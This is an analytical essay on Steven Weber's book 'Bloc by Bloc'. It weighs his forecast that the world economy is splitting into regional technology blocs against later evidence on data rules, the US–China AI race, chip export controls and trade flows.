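# Steven Weber's "Bloc by Bloc" and its forecast of regional economic blocs

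## The book and the kind of global firm it calls obsolete

Steven Weber's *Bloc by Bloc: How to Build a Global Enterprise for the New Regional Order* is about how global companies and other organizations should arrange themselves as the world economy divides into regions. Harvard University Press published it on October 22, 2019. Weber, who has since retired, taught political science and information studies at the University of California, Berkeley, and for nine years directed its Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, a think tank. His best-known earlier book is *The Success of Open Source* (2004), on why programmers write software that anyone may copy and change.

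As a consultant in the early 2000s, Weber spent several years advising IBM's strategy group while it worked out the idea of the globally integrated enterprise (GIE), a firm that places each piece of its work wherever in the world it is done best and runs the whole as one system. He writes in the preface to *Bloc by Bloc* that the logic of the GIE "grounds this book", although he now believes the world has moved past it.

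Weber starts from economic geography, the study of where economic activity happens and why. He argues that the world economy is splitting into a few regional systems, each with dense internal links but only loose ties to the others. He defines a region, or bloc, as a group of economies that share technology rules and standards, whether or not they are neighbors. Governments set the boundaries, chiefly through rules on the flow and use of data, so Japan can belong to America's bloc despite being in East Asia. Weber attributes the split to economic nationalism (policy that puts domestic jobs, industry and data ahead of open exchange), the economics of data, and the decline of the US-led system of international standards that grew up after World War II. He concludes that a firm that wants to reach the whole world should run three or four largely separate copies of itself.

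In chapter 1, Weber says that his account is no "point prediction" and that he means to defend "some hypotheses" about the new landscape. He borrows the philosopher Karl Popper's image of theory as a searchlight, which picks out some parts of reality and leaves others dark, and he admits to pointing it at what is new and surprising. He is candid about this limit, but it makes the thesis harder to refute, since he can always reply that any continuity was outside what he chose to examine. Some of his claims are still firm enough to check, such as the claim that the 2020s are too late for a company to become a GIE.

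*Bloc by Bloc* seems to have drawn little outside scrutiny. A search for independent reviews found bookseller and catalog pages, but no reviews in academic journals or newspapers. The praise in circulation comes from the book's jacket, where Janice Stein of the University of Toronto finds it "brimming with new and provocative ideas" and Abraham Newman of Georgetown University calls it a "must-read". Such endorsements are weak evidence that the argument holds, because publishers collect them to sell books.

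### From chartered company to globally integrated enterprise

Weber bases his argument that the globally integrated enterprise (GIE) is finished on a history in which each form of global firm suits its period and later becomes outdated. He defines a period by its technology and by what states will allow.

Weber begins with the British East India Company, which received its royal charter on December 31, 1600. Its merchants wanted Asian spices, but there was little demand for English wool in the tropics, and sending gold abroad was unpopular at home. The ideal voyage therefore took wool to Japan to trade for silver, took the silver to Java to trade for spices, and brought the spices back to England. For much of the early 1700s the company paid its shareholders a regular 8 percent dividend, and by the end of the 1770s it had about 67,000 troops. The British state took it over in stages. In 1773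 Parliament gave itself three of the five nominations to the governing council in Calcutta. The government claimed sovereignty over the company's Indian territories in 1813 and nationalized the company in 1858. Weber concludes that a borderless company lasts only as long as a state consents to it.

The multinational of the 1970s had no army, but it had a clear nationality. General Electric was American and Toyota was Japanese, wherever their plants were. US firms had set up subsidiaries in Europe during the 1960s, partly to get inside markets that governments might close, and later in Japan, partly to learn from manufacturers who had overtaken them. The US firms kept research, design and patents at headquarters. Weber calls the firm of the 1990s the transnational. By then, subsidiaries were supplying components to a worldwide network as well as serving local customers. He lists the transnational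 as a separate stage in chapter 1 but never distinguishes it sharply from the multinational, so the main break in his account comes with the GIE.

That idea reached the public through *The Globally Integrated Enterprise* (2006), a *Foreign Affairs* article by Samuel Palmisano, then IBM's chief executive. He dated the history differently. In his account, the nineteenth-century firm manufactured at home and shipped abroad. The multinational arose after 1914 as a way to cope with trade barriers, when war and then tariffs blocked those exports and companies such as General Motors and Ford built plants inside the markets they wanted to sell to. Weber's separate regional copies look more like that older multinational than like anything IBM was planning in 2006.

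The GIE was a bet that the barriers were going for good. Palmisano defined it as a company whose strategy, management and operations all serve one goal, "the integration of production and value delivery worldwide". Both men rest it on the same three changes:

- Economic nationalism had faded since the 1970s, and governments had freed trade and investment.
- Information technology had slashed the cost of coordination. Container ships had already made it cheap to move a car engine from Japan to Thailand. The remaining expense lay in knowing which engine to send, how to build the car around it and how to tune it, and the internet cut that expense too.
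- Companies had begun to run tasks such as purchasing and payroll in standardized ways, so that one supplier's piece could replace another's.

An ordinary multinational has a personnel department in every country. In Weber's example of personnel work at IBM, a globally integrated enterprise (GIE) instead combines that work into a single unit that serves its employees everywhere, sells the same service to other companies, and lets outsiders compete to do parts of it. Software could follow the same pattern, with a group around Bangalore writing device drivers (the small programs that let a computer control a printer or a disk) for every IBM product. IBM did turn a back-office site in Bangalore into a center that served its business worldwide. *Going Global with the Globally Integrated Enterprise*, an account from Dartmouth's Tuck School of Business, reports that under Palmisano, IBM joined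 its regionally managed core functions across borders and ran them globally, while it moved managers and decisions out of headquarters and closer to clients.

Other companies did versions of this. Cement is too heavy to ship far, so the Mexican cement maker CEMEX moved knowledge instead. Each time it bought a foreign company, it sent in a team to install its own procedures and look for local ones worth copying. One observer estimated that it picked up fifteen to thirty per purchase. The consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble reorganized around global product units in the late 1990s and opened its research to outside partners. Its earnings per share grew by 5 percent a year from 1997 to 2000 and by 17 percent a year from 2001 to 2006. Weber treats this as a sign that the approach was working, but the numbers come from the company's own annual reports and cover years when the world economy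 was mostly growing fast, so they don't isolate the effect of the reorganization.

The GIE needed rather little from governments, mainly good education and workable global rules on intellectual property. But a company that scattered its work this way had to believe that trade would keep growing faster than output, that the internet would stay open, and that politicians would keep seeing information technology as a source of growth and leave it mostly alone. Weber insists that these beliefs were reasonable in the early 2000s.

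### How the model is supposed to have undermined itself

Weber thinks the GIE was the right design for a decade at most. In chapter 4 he blames its failure on competition, intellectual property and jobs. He calls the failure "endogenous", meaning that the model would have broken down even without an outside shock.

Competition was weaker than the GIE model predicted, and a few incumbents kept gains that were expected to spread. A GIE was supposed to give work to the best supplier anywhere, so that newcomers could rise and no leader was safe. Business writers called the expected result hypercompetition. As evidence against it, Weber cites a 2015 paper by the economists Jason Furman and Peter Orszag on publicly traded US firms outside finance. From about 2001, the most profitable tenth of these firms pulled far ahead of the rest, eventually earning nearly 100 percent on their invested capital.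 Of the firms that earned more than 25 percent in 2003, 85 percent were still doing so ten years later.

Intellectual property posed a different kind of problem, because a firm that spreads design work over many countries needs roughly compatible rules on who owns an idea. Weber thinks governments should have let companies and users bargain over new arrangements, such as the open-source software IBM had bet heavily on, and stepped in only against theft. Instead, the disputes became moral fights. HIV drugs cost $10,000 to $15,000 per patient per year in the United States when the Indian manufacturer Cipla offered them to the charity Médecins Sans Frontières for $350. Thirty-nine drug companies, backed by the US government, went to court against a South African law that allowed cheaper imports, and dropped the case after serious damage to their reputations. The American recording industry sued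 people who shared music files, including a twelve-year-old girl. Washington came to see Chinese copying as a growing threat, while many in China and elsewhere saw US demands for stricter rules as a form of imperialism.

The argument about jobs contrasts stocks with flows. A country's stock of jobs is the number it has at a given moment, and the flow is the value firms create as work moves around the world. The GIE's supporters cared about the flow and could argue that more of it would leave the world richer overall. But voters and politicians count the stock, so they see a factory closing in the Midwest as a loss, however much value the move creates elsewhere.

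Weber borrows an analogy from the trade economist Richard Baldwin that explains why workers in a firm's home country may be right to worry. Ordinary trade is like two soccer clubs swapping players, which benefits both. A globally integrated enterprise (GIE) is more like the coach of the better team spending weekends training the worse one. The coach profits and the league gets more competitive, but the better team's players may gain nothing. Weber answers that the coach also brings lessons home. Those lessons help the firm more than they help workers who have lost their jobs.

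The decline in factory jobs sharpened the conflict. Manufacturing provided about 25 percent of US employment at its peak in the 1950s and less than 10 percent in 2017, and other rich countries saw similar declines. Weber cites the economist Dani Rodrik's finding that many developing countries have been losing manufacturing at much lower incomes than the rich countries had when their own decline began. Governments everywhere were competing for manufacturing even as its share of employment shrank, which Weber calls a "manufacturing fetish". Companies also contributed to the conflict. A former IBM strategist told Weber that IBM and similar firms had focused too much on finding cheap labor in India and had created too little that was new.

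### Built-in failure or the 2008 crisis

A rival explanation is that the global financial crisis ended a model that was working. Figures Weber takes from a 2016 McKinsey Global Institute report give it some support. Cross-border flows of goods, services and finance grew about twice as fast as the world economy for most of two decades and reached a record 53 percent of world GDP in 2007. They had fallen to 31 percent by 2009 and recovered only to 39 percent by 2014. Weber places the GIE's turning point around 2006, which is awkward because this broad measure of integration set its record a year later and then fell during the banking crisis.

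However, the measure combines finance with trade, and a banking crisis directly shrinks cross-border lending regardless of what manufacturers do. The weak recovery fits Weber's argument better, since flows had regained only 8 of the 22 lost points by 2014. But this is not conclusive either, because economies often recover slowly from banking crises.

Weber's dating of the quarrels is better supported. The court fights over HIV drugs and music, and the widening gap in profits, all came before 2008. So did a meeting in Salzburg in February 2007, where Weber ran a planning exercise for negotiators in the Doha round, a set of world trade talks already six years old. The participants described growing economic nationalism as a danger, and the next morning they put the exercise aside. In 2006 Palmisano warned that discontent with globalization could bring protectionist governments to power or feed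 "more extreme forms of nationalism", and that intellectual property would become a major geopolitical issue, but he thought leaders could manage these dangers. In a sequel ten years later, which Weber quotes, he complained that many managers had used the model only to cut costs.

But the GIE did not necessarily cause the strains that came before the crisis. Manufacturing's share of American jobs was falling long before IBM drew up its plans, and the HIV dispute grew out of drug patents and prices. The hunt for cheap labor is the only pressure that clearly came from firms acting as GIEs, and if Palmisano's complaint is right, even that was partly a choice. Weber raises the possibility that the GIE and the crisis had common causes, which would make it pointless to imagine one without the other, but he does not develop the idea. He also wavers, saying in chapter 1 that slower change would not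 have mattered much to the outcome, at the end of chapter 4 that it is impossible to know, and in chapter 5 that the crisis "accelerated" the decline.

Weber's evidence supports the claim that the GIE depended on political goodwill, which was already declining before 2008, and that the crisis eroded much of what remained. This is a weaker claim than that the GIE was built to fail, but his forecast of blocs requires only that the conditions behind the GIE have gone and that the new ones push economies apart.

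## How data, standards and nationalism are supposed to create blocs

In chapter 5, Weber lists four conditions that he expects to shape the world economy of the 2020s:

- Economic nationalism is rising, above all over jobs and data.
- Information technology no longer cuts the cost of coordination as quickly as it did. Wages in rich and poor countries are converging, and making goods near the customer is getting cheaper, so there is less to gain from spreading work around the world.
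- Standard business processes are running into government rules on procurement (what public bodies may buy, and from whom) and on data localization, the legal duty to store or process data about a country's people inside that country.
- Capital is cheap and plentiful, but demand is weak and growth is slow.

Weak demand is new, while the other conditions are the reverse of those that made the GIE possible. Cheap capital ended as US inflation reached a forty-year high in 2022 and the Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate from near zero to above 5 percent by the middle of 2023.

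Slow growth is central to Weber's argument because he thinks it encourages nationalism. The world economy grew 5.4 percent in 2010, as it recovered from the financial crisis, but only about 3.1 percent in 2016. The median American household earned just under $59,000 in 1999, after adjusting for inflation, and did not earn that much again until 2016. When incomes stall for seventeen years, voters look for something to blame, such as automation, Chinese factories or their own government.

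Weber expected the slowdown to last, for two reasons that he thinks work together. The economist Robert Gordon argues that inventions such as electricity and indoor plumbing gave the mid-twentieth century an unusual boost, and that aging populations, inequality and public debt now hold growth back. Larry Summers, another economist, blames weak demand. After the crisis, households and firms saved to pay off debt, so businesses saw little reason to invest.

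Nationalism then spreads towards a tipping point. Each government that closes its markets reduces what the others gain from staying open, and once most seem to be closing, none wants to be the last one open. They may all end up poorer, but no government can prevent that by staying open alone. Weber adds that this process itself helps keep growth slow.

Weber gives no evidence of where the tipping point lies, and he admits some surprise that nationalism had not spread faster by 2019. The logic also has a gap, because a small country that relies on imports may still gain from keeping its market open after others close theirs, and governments that lose access to one market can open to each other. In January 2026, after a year of US tariff increases, the European Union signed a trade agreement with the South American bloc Mercosur and concluded talks on another with India. Blocs could also form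 through governments choosing partners in this way, without the general rush to close markets that Weber describes.

### From permissionless to responsible innovation

Weber also expects regions to disagree about how freely people may try out new technology. Permissionless innovation means that anyone may launch a product unless someone shows that it is dangerous. The precautionary principle instead requires the inventor to show first that the product is safe.

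The internet made the permissionless approach practical, because it carries any data regardless of purpose and a programmer can start a service without asking the network's owner. Wi-Fi grew in a similar way. In 1985 the US Federal Communications Commission opened some little-valued radio bands to unlicensed use. Engineers agreed on a common standard in 1997, and within a few years Wi-Fi was in laptops, hotels and cafés. Inside companies, Clayton Christensen's *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997) encouraged managers to set up protected units that could develop risky products without the usual approvals.

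Uber applied the idea to whole cities. It began service before settling whether it was legal, expecting to win so many satisfied customers that regulators would not dare to stop it. From about 2014, governments in several countries pushed back. In 2016 Uber left Austin, Texas, because the city required fingerprint checks for drivers.

Around 2017, people in the industry began to speak of "responsible innovation", meaning that an inventor should weigh harm to outsiders, unintended consequences and general risk before going ahead. Weber concedes that the term has no agreed definition. The vagueness matters to his forecast because each society will decide for itself what counts as responsible. He expects Beijing to favor machine learning (software that improves at a task by finding patterns in data) when it helps the state with social and financial control, and expects Americans and Europeans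 to restrict many of the same uses over privacy and fairness. A global company would then need different products for different regions.

This is plausible, but most of Weber's cases are American, and the Austin dispute was between a company and a single city. These cases are better evidence that governments lost patience with unapproved experiments than that regions were moving apart.

### The data loop

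Chapter 6 contains what Weber calls "probably the most important argument in the book". He had published parts of it in a journal article, *Data, Development, and Growth* (2017), in which he asked whether it matters for a country's development if it exports raw data and imports finished data products. His answer is that it does, because of positive feedback, a process in which a change causes more change in the same direction:

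1. People use a product, and their use produces data.
2. The company uses the data to improve its machine learning, and with it the product.
3. The better product attracts more users, who produce more data.

Success also draws in skilled engineers and investors, which speeds up the loop.

Weber's example is Uber in Paris. Uber learns from each ride about traffic and about where people go at what hour. It takes this raw data out of France and uses it to improve its algorithms. If a mayor of Paris later wants to redesign public transport, Uber has the information she needs and can charge a high price for it, so France supplies the raw material and buys back the finished product.

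In ordinary trade, exchange rates partly limit such imbalances. The currency of a country with a large surplus tends to rise, which makes its exports more expensive and its imports cheaper. Weber finds no equivalent for data. To support his view that a few countries dominate, he cites a 2016 study by Aurelien Faravelon and colleagues of the most visited websites in many countries. They found influential platform businesses in only eleven countries, with thirty-two of the businesses based in the United States and five in China. In France and Britain, more than 70 percent of visits to such platforms went to foreign companies.

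A country can try to defend itself through data localization, which requires companies to keep data at home. Weber thinks the direct effects are small, since the country gains a few data center jobs and the foreign company loses some economies of scale. The larger question is whether keeping data at home helps local companies build data products. A country could keep a copy of the data it sends abroad, but Weber argues that data gains value when companies combine it with other data, so the company that collects from everywhere will still have an advantage.

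However, a single country may be too weak to impose its terms. Weber imagines a San Francisco company that pays a firm in a mid-sized European country to clean its data. If the government there demands that the deal include more valuable work, the company can leave, because it has few buildings or machines to abandon. Weber compares the work to a call center, which seldom grows into a software industry.

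Weber therefore expects a new form of import substitution. In the 1950s and 1960s, many developing countries used tariffs and subsidies to build entire industries at home. In the data version, governments would pay to create and keep data, much as they pay for education. Companies would similarly own more stages of production. For instance, a detergent maker might buy a washing machine company because sensors in the machines record how the detergent performs.

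Weber gives little detail on how this would lead to blocs. If companies can easily leave a mid-sized country, only a market as large as the European Union can enforce such demands. He mentions a European data industry, but only as one option for a country in this position, which could also join the American or Chinese system or play the two off against each other. He also says little about why the older kind of import substitution so often left countries with expensive, inefficient factories. He explains well why governments will want to keep data at home, but much less well what they will gain from it.

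### Whether more data keeps winning

A simple calculation, which is an illustration and not Weber's own, brings out what the loop depends on. Two companies divide a market, and the leader's share this year is s. Its share next year is

next share = s^a / (s^a + (1 − s)^a)

The number a measures how strongly a lead in users, and so in data, helps a company win the next round of users. If a is 1, the shares never change. If a is 1.5, a leader with 60 percent of the market has about 65 percent a year later and 71 percent the year after that. If a is 0.5, the same leader drops to about 55 percent after one year, and the companies drift toward equal shares.

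The argument therefore needs increasing returns (a > 1). Weber writes that collections of data become "disproportionately more valuable" as they grow, but he offers no measurements. In practice, each extra batch of similar data usually improves a machine learning system less than the batch before. Returns could still be increasing, because a slightly better search engine may win most of the customers. Weber acknowledges that users can switch between rival services and that no loop runs forever, but he thinks this gives countries on the losing side little reassurance.

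Six months before the book came out, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that takes funding from technology companies, attacked the idea that countries should hold on to data. Its paper *The False Appeal of Data Nationalism* (2019) mainly argues that value comes from how people use data, not where they store it. A $1 billion Apple data center in North Carolina created only 50 full-time jobs, plus about 250 in local support work such as security and maintenance. Data localization also raises the price of cloud computing for every local business that depends on it.

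The job figures barely weaken Weber's argument, since he already concedes that the direct gains are small. A stronger objection is that most countries gain more from using technology widely than from producing it. A farmer who checks crop prices on a phone is no better off if the phone is made locally and costs more. ITIF's funders would lose money from localization, which is a reason for caution, but the objection holds regardless of who makes it. It does not address Weber's other worry, that countries that only buy data products will lack power over the countries that make them.

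*Production, Trade, and Cross-Border Data Flows* (Chang, Cong and colleagues, 2023) presents a mathematical model of trade with a more hopeful result. In the model, consumers produce raw data as a by-product, and companies at home or abroad turn it into information that they use in production. Countries where data matters less in production supply more of the raw data, and data-intensive countries turn it into knowledge. This is close to the exchange Weber fears, yet the countries that supply more raw data enjoy a "latecomer's advantage", and cross-border data flows raise welfare. The result shows that exporting raw data need not make a country poorer, but it rests on the model's assumptions, not on evidence of what happened to actual countries.

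### What the AI race suggests

Competition between American and Chinese AI models offers a rough test of how much data matters. Weber reports that many people in the late 2010s thought China's nearly 800 million internet users gave it a large structural advantage in machine learning. In 2017 Beijing planned to match the United States in AI by 2020 and lead the world by 2030.

So far the United States has stayed ahead. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that every model at the frontier from 2023 to December 2025 was American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen.

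Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese AI models in 2026 vary with the test. Stanford's AI Index declared the gap "effectively closed", with the best American model 2.7 percent ahead in March, according to Business Today (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference at around 3 percent. But harder tests, and tests whose questions are not public, tend to show a wider gap. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), judged the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind, although it looked only about two months behind on the tests that DeepSeek chose to report. CAISI has an obvious national interest in the result, but it committed to its set of tests in advance.

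The same thing happened with Kimi, a family of models from the Chinese company Moonshot. In July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that Kimi K3 had wiped out most of the American advantage, but the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it well below the newest leading models at hacking tasks. By December the top Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Qi Ruifeng's essay on why American models have pulled ahead again, *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026), points out that the Kimi model ranked twelfth. It had ranked fourth before Artificial Analysis added more software engineering, scientific research and unpublished questions in late October.

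These results count against the idea that the country with the most users wins. They are less clear on whether leaders pull away. A strong feedback loop would be expected to make the lag in months grow steadily, but it has moved up and down. However, when progress speeds up, the difference in ability can widen even if the lag stays at eight months.

Computing power explains part of the American lead. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that OpenAI used about sixteen times as much computation to train GPT-5 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2 Thinking, a weaker model from the same year. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence contrasts American labs' reliance on plentiful chips with Chinese labs' greater efficiency. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) links a Chinese lag of up to nine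 months to chip export controls and a crackdown on distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one.

More computation does not guarantee a better model. By Epoch AI's estimates, the American company xAI used nearly ninety times as much computation to train Grok 3 as DeepSeek used for R1, and the two models scored about the same. Qi credits much of China's earlier progress to efficient engineering. He suspects that American labs may now be benefiting from a new loop in which AI systems help build their successors. If Qi is right, Weber may have been correct about runaway leaders but wrong about what drives them.

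Chatbots learn largely from public text and code, while Weber had in mind private data from rides, payments and household machines, so the comparison offers little evidence about whether his loop works for self-driving cars. It is more relevant to his fear of natural monopoly, a market in which one firm ends up serving everyone. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading American companies and dozens of strong Chinese ones. Weber expected this concentration in two countries, but there is plenty of competition inside them. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, have been only about four months behind the best closed ones. A country that lacks a great store of data can start from an open-weight model.

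### Two forecasts from chapter 1

Weber predicted that governments' obsession with manufacturing would "finally start to fade". He reasoned that physical goods wear out with use while data products can improve, so politicians would come to care more about data. Governments have come to care about data, but they care no less about factories. In 2022 the US Congress set aside $39 billion to subsidize chip factories. When President Trump announced sweeping tariffs in April 2025, he promised that jobs and factories would "come roaring back". In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs that rested on emergency powers, but its ruling did not affect those on steel and cars, which rest on another law. China's Communist Party, in its October 2025 proposals for the next five-year plan, called for keeping manufacturing at a reasonable share of the economy.

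Weber also predicted that economies would grow faster than the low rates expected after the financial crisis, because several regional systems would spread risk and allow more experiments. As an example of those low rates, he cites the early 2017 forecasts by the International Monetary Fund (IMF) of 3.4 percent world growth for that year and 3.6 percent for 2018. In October 2025 the IMF put growth at 3.3 percent for 2024 and projected 3.2 percent for 2025 and 3.1 percent for 2026, all lower than the forecasts he thought disappointing. The pandemic and the war in Ukraine account for some of the shortfall, so we cannot tell from these figures whether regional systems help or hurt growth.

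This optimism is hard to reconcile with chapter 5, where Weber expects slow growth to persist. He could mean that stagnation comes first and blocs later end it, but he gives no dates and never links the two predictions. That sequence would also create a problem, because in his account slow growth strengthens the nationalism that creates blocs. Blocs that revived growth would therefore weaken one of the forces holding them together.

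## The US–China rivalry and whether blocs have formed

Weber thinks only a great power can hold a bloc together. Its government must be able to write rules for data and algorithms, enforce them against huge companies, and offer a market too valuable for those companies to leave. In chapter 7, Weber names the United States and China as the clear centers, and adds the European Union if it stays united. He suggests India or the United Arab Emirates, perhaps backed by Saudi Arabia, as a possible fourth, but acknowledges that any newcomer may be too late.

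Weber expects American influence over cross-border rules to grow, "but only in some parts of the world", while China's grows in its own region. He dismisses the liberal international order, the idea that US power upholds one open system for everyone, as a "rhetorical mirage". He expects China's rules to put access to data ahead of privacy. He thinks Chinese companies would adapt easily because they already work closely with the state, while American companies that see themselves as independent of government would have to change more.

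Other governments then choose which rule-maker to follow. Weber expects friction where that choice conflicts with physical geography, as in Japan, because governments still care about borders and natural resources even when their data flows elsewhere. He sees similar risks for Australia, the Baltic states, and Britain if it joins an American data system while still tied to Europe.

Japan has behaved much as Weber expected. In July 2023 it restricted exports of 23 types of chipmaking equipment, after the United States pressed its allies to match its own limits on China. Friction with China followed too. In November 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi suggested that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could justify a Japanese military response, and China told its citizens to avoid traveling to Japan and stopped buying Japanese seafood. That dispute was about territory and an alliance that predates the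 internet, so it would probably have happened without any technological bloc.

### Whether weaker ties make conflict more likely

In chapter 1, Weber predicts a more dangerous world. He argues that trade between the major powers has partly restrained them, and that this restraint will weaken as the regions separate. He also argues that faster growth will raise the risk of economic and military conflict, contrary to the usual view that prosperity calms rivalries.

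Weber barely defends the claim about growth. The closest he comes in chapter 7 is a discussion of crime. If one region bans a digital product that another permits, such as computer-generated pornography of real people, smugglers can profit. They cannot take their disputes to court, so some will settle them by force. This plausibly explains gang violence, but it has little to do with war between great powers.

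Chapter 7 also reverses the claim about trade. Weber compares two theories:

- Commercial liberalism holds that trade discourages war because war would destroy the gains from trade. Norman Angell argued along these lines in *The Great Illusion*, shortly before World War I.
- Structural realism holds that countries with few ties have less to quarrel about, as the United States and the Soviet Union did during the Cold War.

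Weber favors the second theory and concludes that less interdependence "will tend to reduce friction". He argues that companies can move data work cheaply, so the threat of losing it does little to deter a government. The two chapters could be reconciled if he meant fewer quarrels overall but worse ones in places like Japan, though he never says so.

The main objection to chapter 1 is that dependence can be a weapon. Abraham Newman, who praised *Bloc by Bloc* on its jacket, set out this argument with Henry Farrell in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Global networks tend to run through a few hubs, such as the main messaging system between banks. A government with power over a hub can use it to spy on others or cut them off.

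The United States and China both used this kind of power in 2025. Washington at one point raised tariffs on Chinese goods to nearly 150 percent. Nick Bisley recounts in the online magazine Transforming Society that Beijing cut off American access to rare earth magnets, used in motors and weapons, and that the two sides reached a deal in October. Each government could hurt the other only because their economies were linked, but the damage also gave both a reason to settle.

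*How Geopolitics Overran Globalization* (2026), a *Foreign Affairs* essay, agrees with Weber's first chapter and argues that without shared economic gains, little stops US–China competition from spiraling out of control. Russia is the obvious counterexample, since it invaded Ukraine in 2022 despite its large gas sales to Europe. The European Union's share of trade, investment and other exchanges with Russia then fell by an average of 74 percent (Altman and Bastian, *DHL Global Connectedness Tracker*, 2026).

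Trade ties seem to restrain governments when both sides would lose heavily and care about the loss, but they do less to restrain a government that is willing to accept that loss. Fear of being cut off also gives countries a reason to find other suppliers, which may push economies apart more strongly than the data feedback loop Weber relies on.

### How far the United States and China have separated

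The separation is clearest in computer chips. In October 2022 the US government introduced export controls to keep the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them out of China. The US has wavered on this policy since. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200, a powerful chip but not its best, to vetted buyers in China, with the US government taking 25 percent of the proceeds.

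A tighter rule took effect on November 19, 2026. It requires licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. Chinese labs had been using Nvidia chips in overseas data centers without importing them. The rule depends on who uses a chip as well as where it is, so it is close to the kind of border Weber describes. A data center owner in Southeast Asia may now have to choose between American chips and Chinese customers.

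The rule also shows how much the two countries still shared. According to unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026), the Chinese lab Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely.

Trade between the United States and China has also shrunk as a share of world trade. It peaked at 3.6 percent in 2015, then fell to 2.7 percent in 2024 and 2.0 percent in the first nine months of 2025, according to DHL's *Globalization holds firm at a record level* (2026). China supplied 22 percent of US imports in 2017 and 9 percent in early to mid-2025. The drop was especially fast for smartphones. Bisley (2026), in *How geopolitics is remaking globalisation*, reports that China's share of US smartphone imports fell from nearly two thirds to a quarter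 in a single year.

Some of this decoupling, the reduction of trade, investment and technology ties between two economies, only reroutes trade through other countries. Factories in Southeast Asia use many Chinese parts in the goods they sell to Americans. When Altman and Bastian count those parts, they find no meaningful decline through 2024 in the share of US consumption that comes from China. In 2025 Chinese exports to the United States fell by $105 billion, while exports to Southeast Asia rose by $79 billion.

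### Whether the rest of the world has followed

Most countries have not copied the US–China split. Altman and Bastian, of New York University's Stern School of Business, combine fourteen kinds of trade, capital, information and travel into one index. It runs from 0 percent, if nothing crossed borders, to 100 percent, if borders and distance made no difference. The index reached a record 25.4 percent in 2022 and was still about 25 percent in 2025.

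They also sort countries into close US allies, close Chinese allies, and a large group aligned with neither. Over the past decade, only 4 to 6 percent of goods trade, new foreign investment projects and cross-border mergers moved away from geopolitical rivals. Most of this went to neutral countries such as India and Vietnam. If blocs were forming, more of it should have gone to allies.

Another test uses votes in the United Nations General Assembly to measure how far apart trading partners are politically. Since 2021, trade has shifted somewhat toward partners with similar views. Leaving out US–China trade and all trade with Russia removes 89 percent of that shift.

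DHL, a delivery company that earns more when goods cross borders, paid for this research. The figures come mostly from customs offices, the International Monetary Fund and commercial databases, so DHL's interest is more likely to affect which findings are highlighted than the numbers themselves. In 2025 only 12 percent of goods trade ran between the American and Chinese groups. The researchers take this as a sign that rivalry threatens little of world trade, but it could equally mean that trade was already concentrated among friendly countries. However, the American group includes most of the rich world, so its members would trade heavily with one another even without political rivalry.

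Other writers disagree more sharply. Trebesch (2026), in *Globalization without a US Hegemon*, argues that globalization has stalled and the world economy appears to be fragmenting, with sanctions, export controls and tariffs again at its center. *The WhatsApp World Order*, from ECIPE, a Brussels think tank that favors open trade, describes today's trade as resilient, diverse and above all global. Part of the disagreement is about whether to look at government policies or trade flows. Governments have adopted more hostile policies, but companies have so far found ways to keep trading.

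The AI boom has increased trade. Semiconductors and other AI-related goods accounted for 42 percent of the growth in world goods trade in the first three quarters of 2025, and Taiwan's total trade rose by 26 percent. Much of this trade probably took place among American allies, so it is weak evidence against blocs. However, it suggests that AI competition can increase countries' dependence on foreign suppliers as well as reduce it.

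### Why distance does not settle the matter

Goods traveled an average of 5,010 kilometers in the first nine months of 2025, the longest distance on record. The share of trade within major geographic regions fell to a record low of 51 percent. At first sight, these numbers contradict Weber's forecast of a regional order.

Trade distances and the share of trade within geographic regions do not measure whether Weber's blocs have formed. American machinery shipped to Japan travels a long way and counts as trade between regions, although Weber puts both countries in the same bloc. Chinese goods shipped to Japan travel a short way and count as trade within East Asia, although they cross from one of his blocs to another. Blocs of distant allies could therefore form while the average distance of trade grew.

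The same problem affects the evidence that seems to support Weber. In *Globalization Is Defying Expectations. Again* (October 2026), Altman finds early signs of regionalization, driven mainly by East Asia, but still no broad realignment along geopolitical lines. In the earlier figures, the share of trade that stayed within East Asia and the Pacific had risen only from 55 to 56 percent. China's exports to Japan and Taiwan also grew in 2025. If such sales account for the new regional trade, East Asia's trade is becoming more concentrated geographically but less concentrated within the blocs Weber describes.

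Zhao Fujun (2026), a researcher at a Chinese government think tank, expects in *经济全球化走向何方* that the closest trade ties will form within North America, within the European Union, and among the members of the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership (RCEP), an Asia-Pacific trade agreement. Zhao stresses RCEP's rules of origin, which let a manufacturer combine parts from several member countries and still qualify for lower tariffs. Like Weber, Zhao forecasts three main regions, but Zhao's grouping puts three American allies, Japan, South Korea and Australia, in the same region as China.

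### Borders made of rules

Rules on data fit Weber's definition better than shipping distances do, and several have become stricter. In October 2023 the United States withdrew its support for proposals at the World Trade Organization to protect the free flow of data. Since April 2025 it has restricted sales of large sets of sensitive personal data, such as health and location records, to buyers linked to China and a few other countries. Weber thought it obvious that self-driving cars that send data to China would not be allowed on the New Jersey Turnpike. In January 2025 the US government banned the sale of passenger cars with Chinese software for self-driving or for outside connections, starting with the 2027 model year.

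DHL reports that the globalization of information has slowed since 2021 and that limits on data flows may now be a significant cause. Reduced scientific collaboration between the United States and China is another. But in March 2024 China relaxed some of its requirements for sending data abroad after foreign companies complained.

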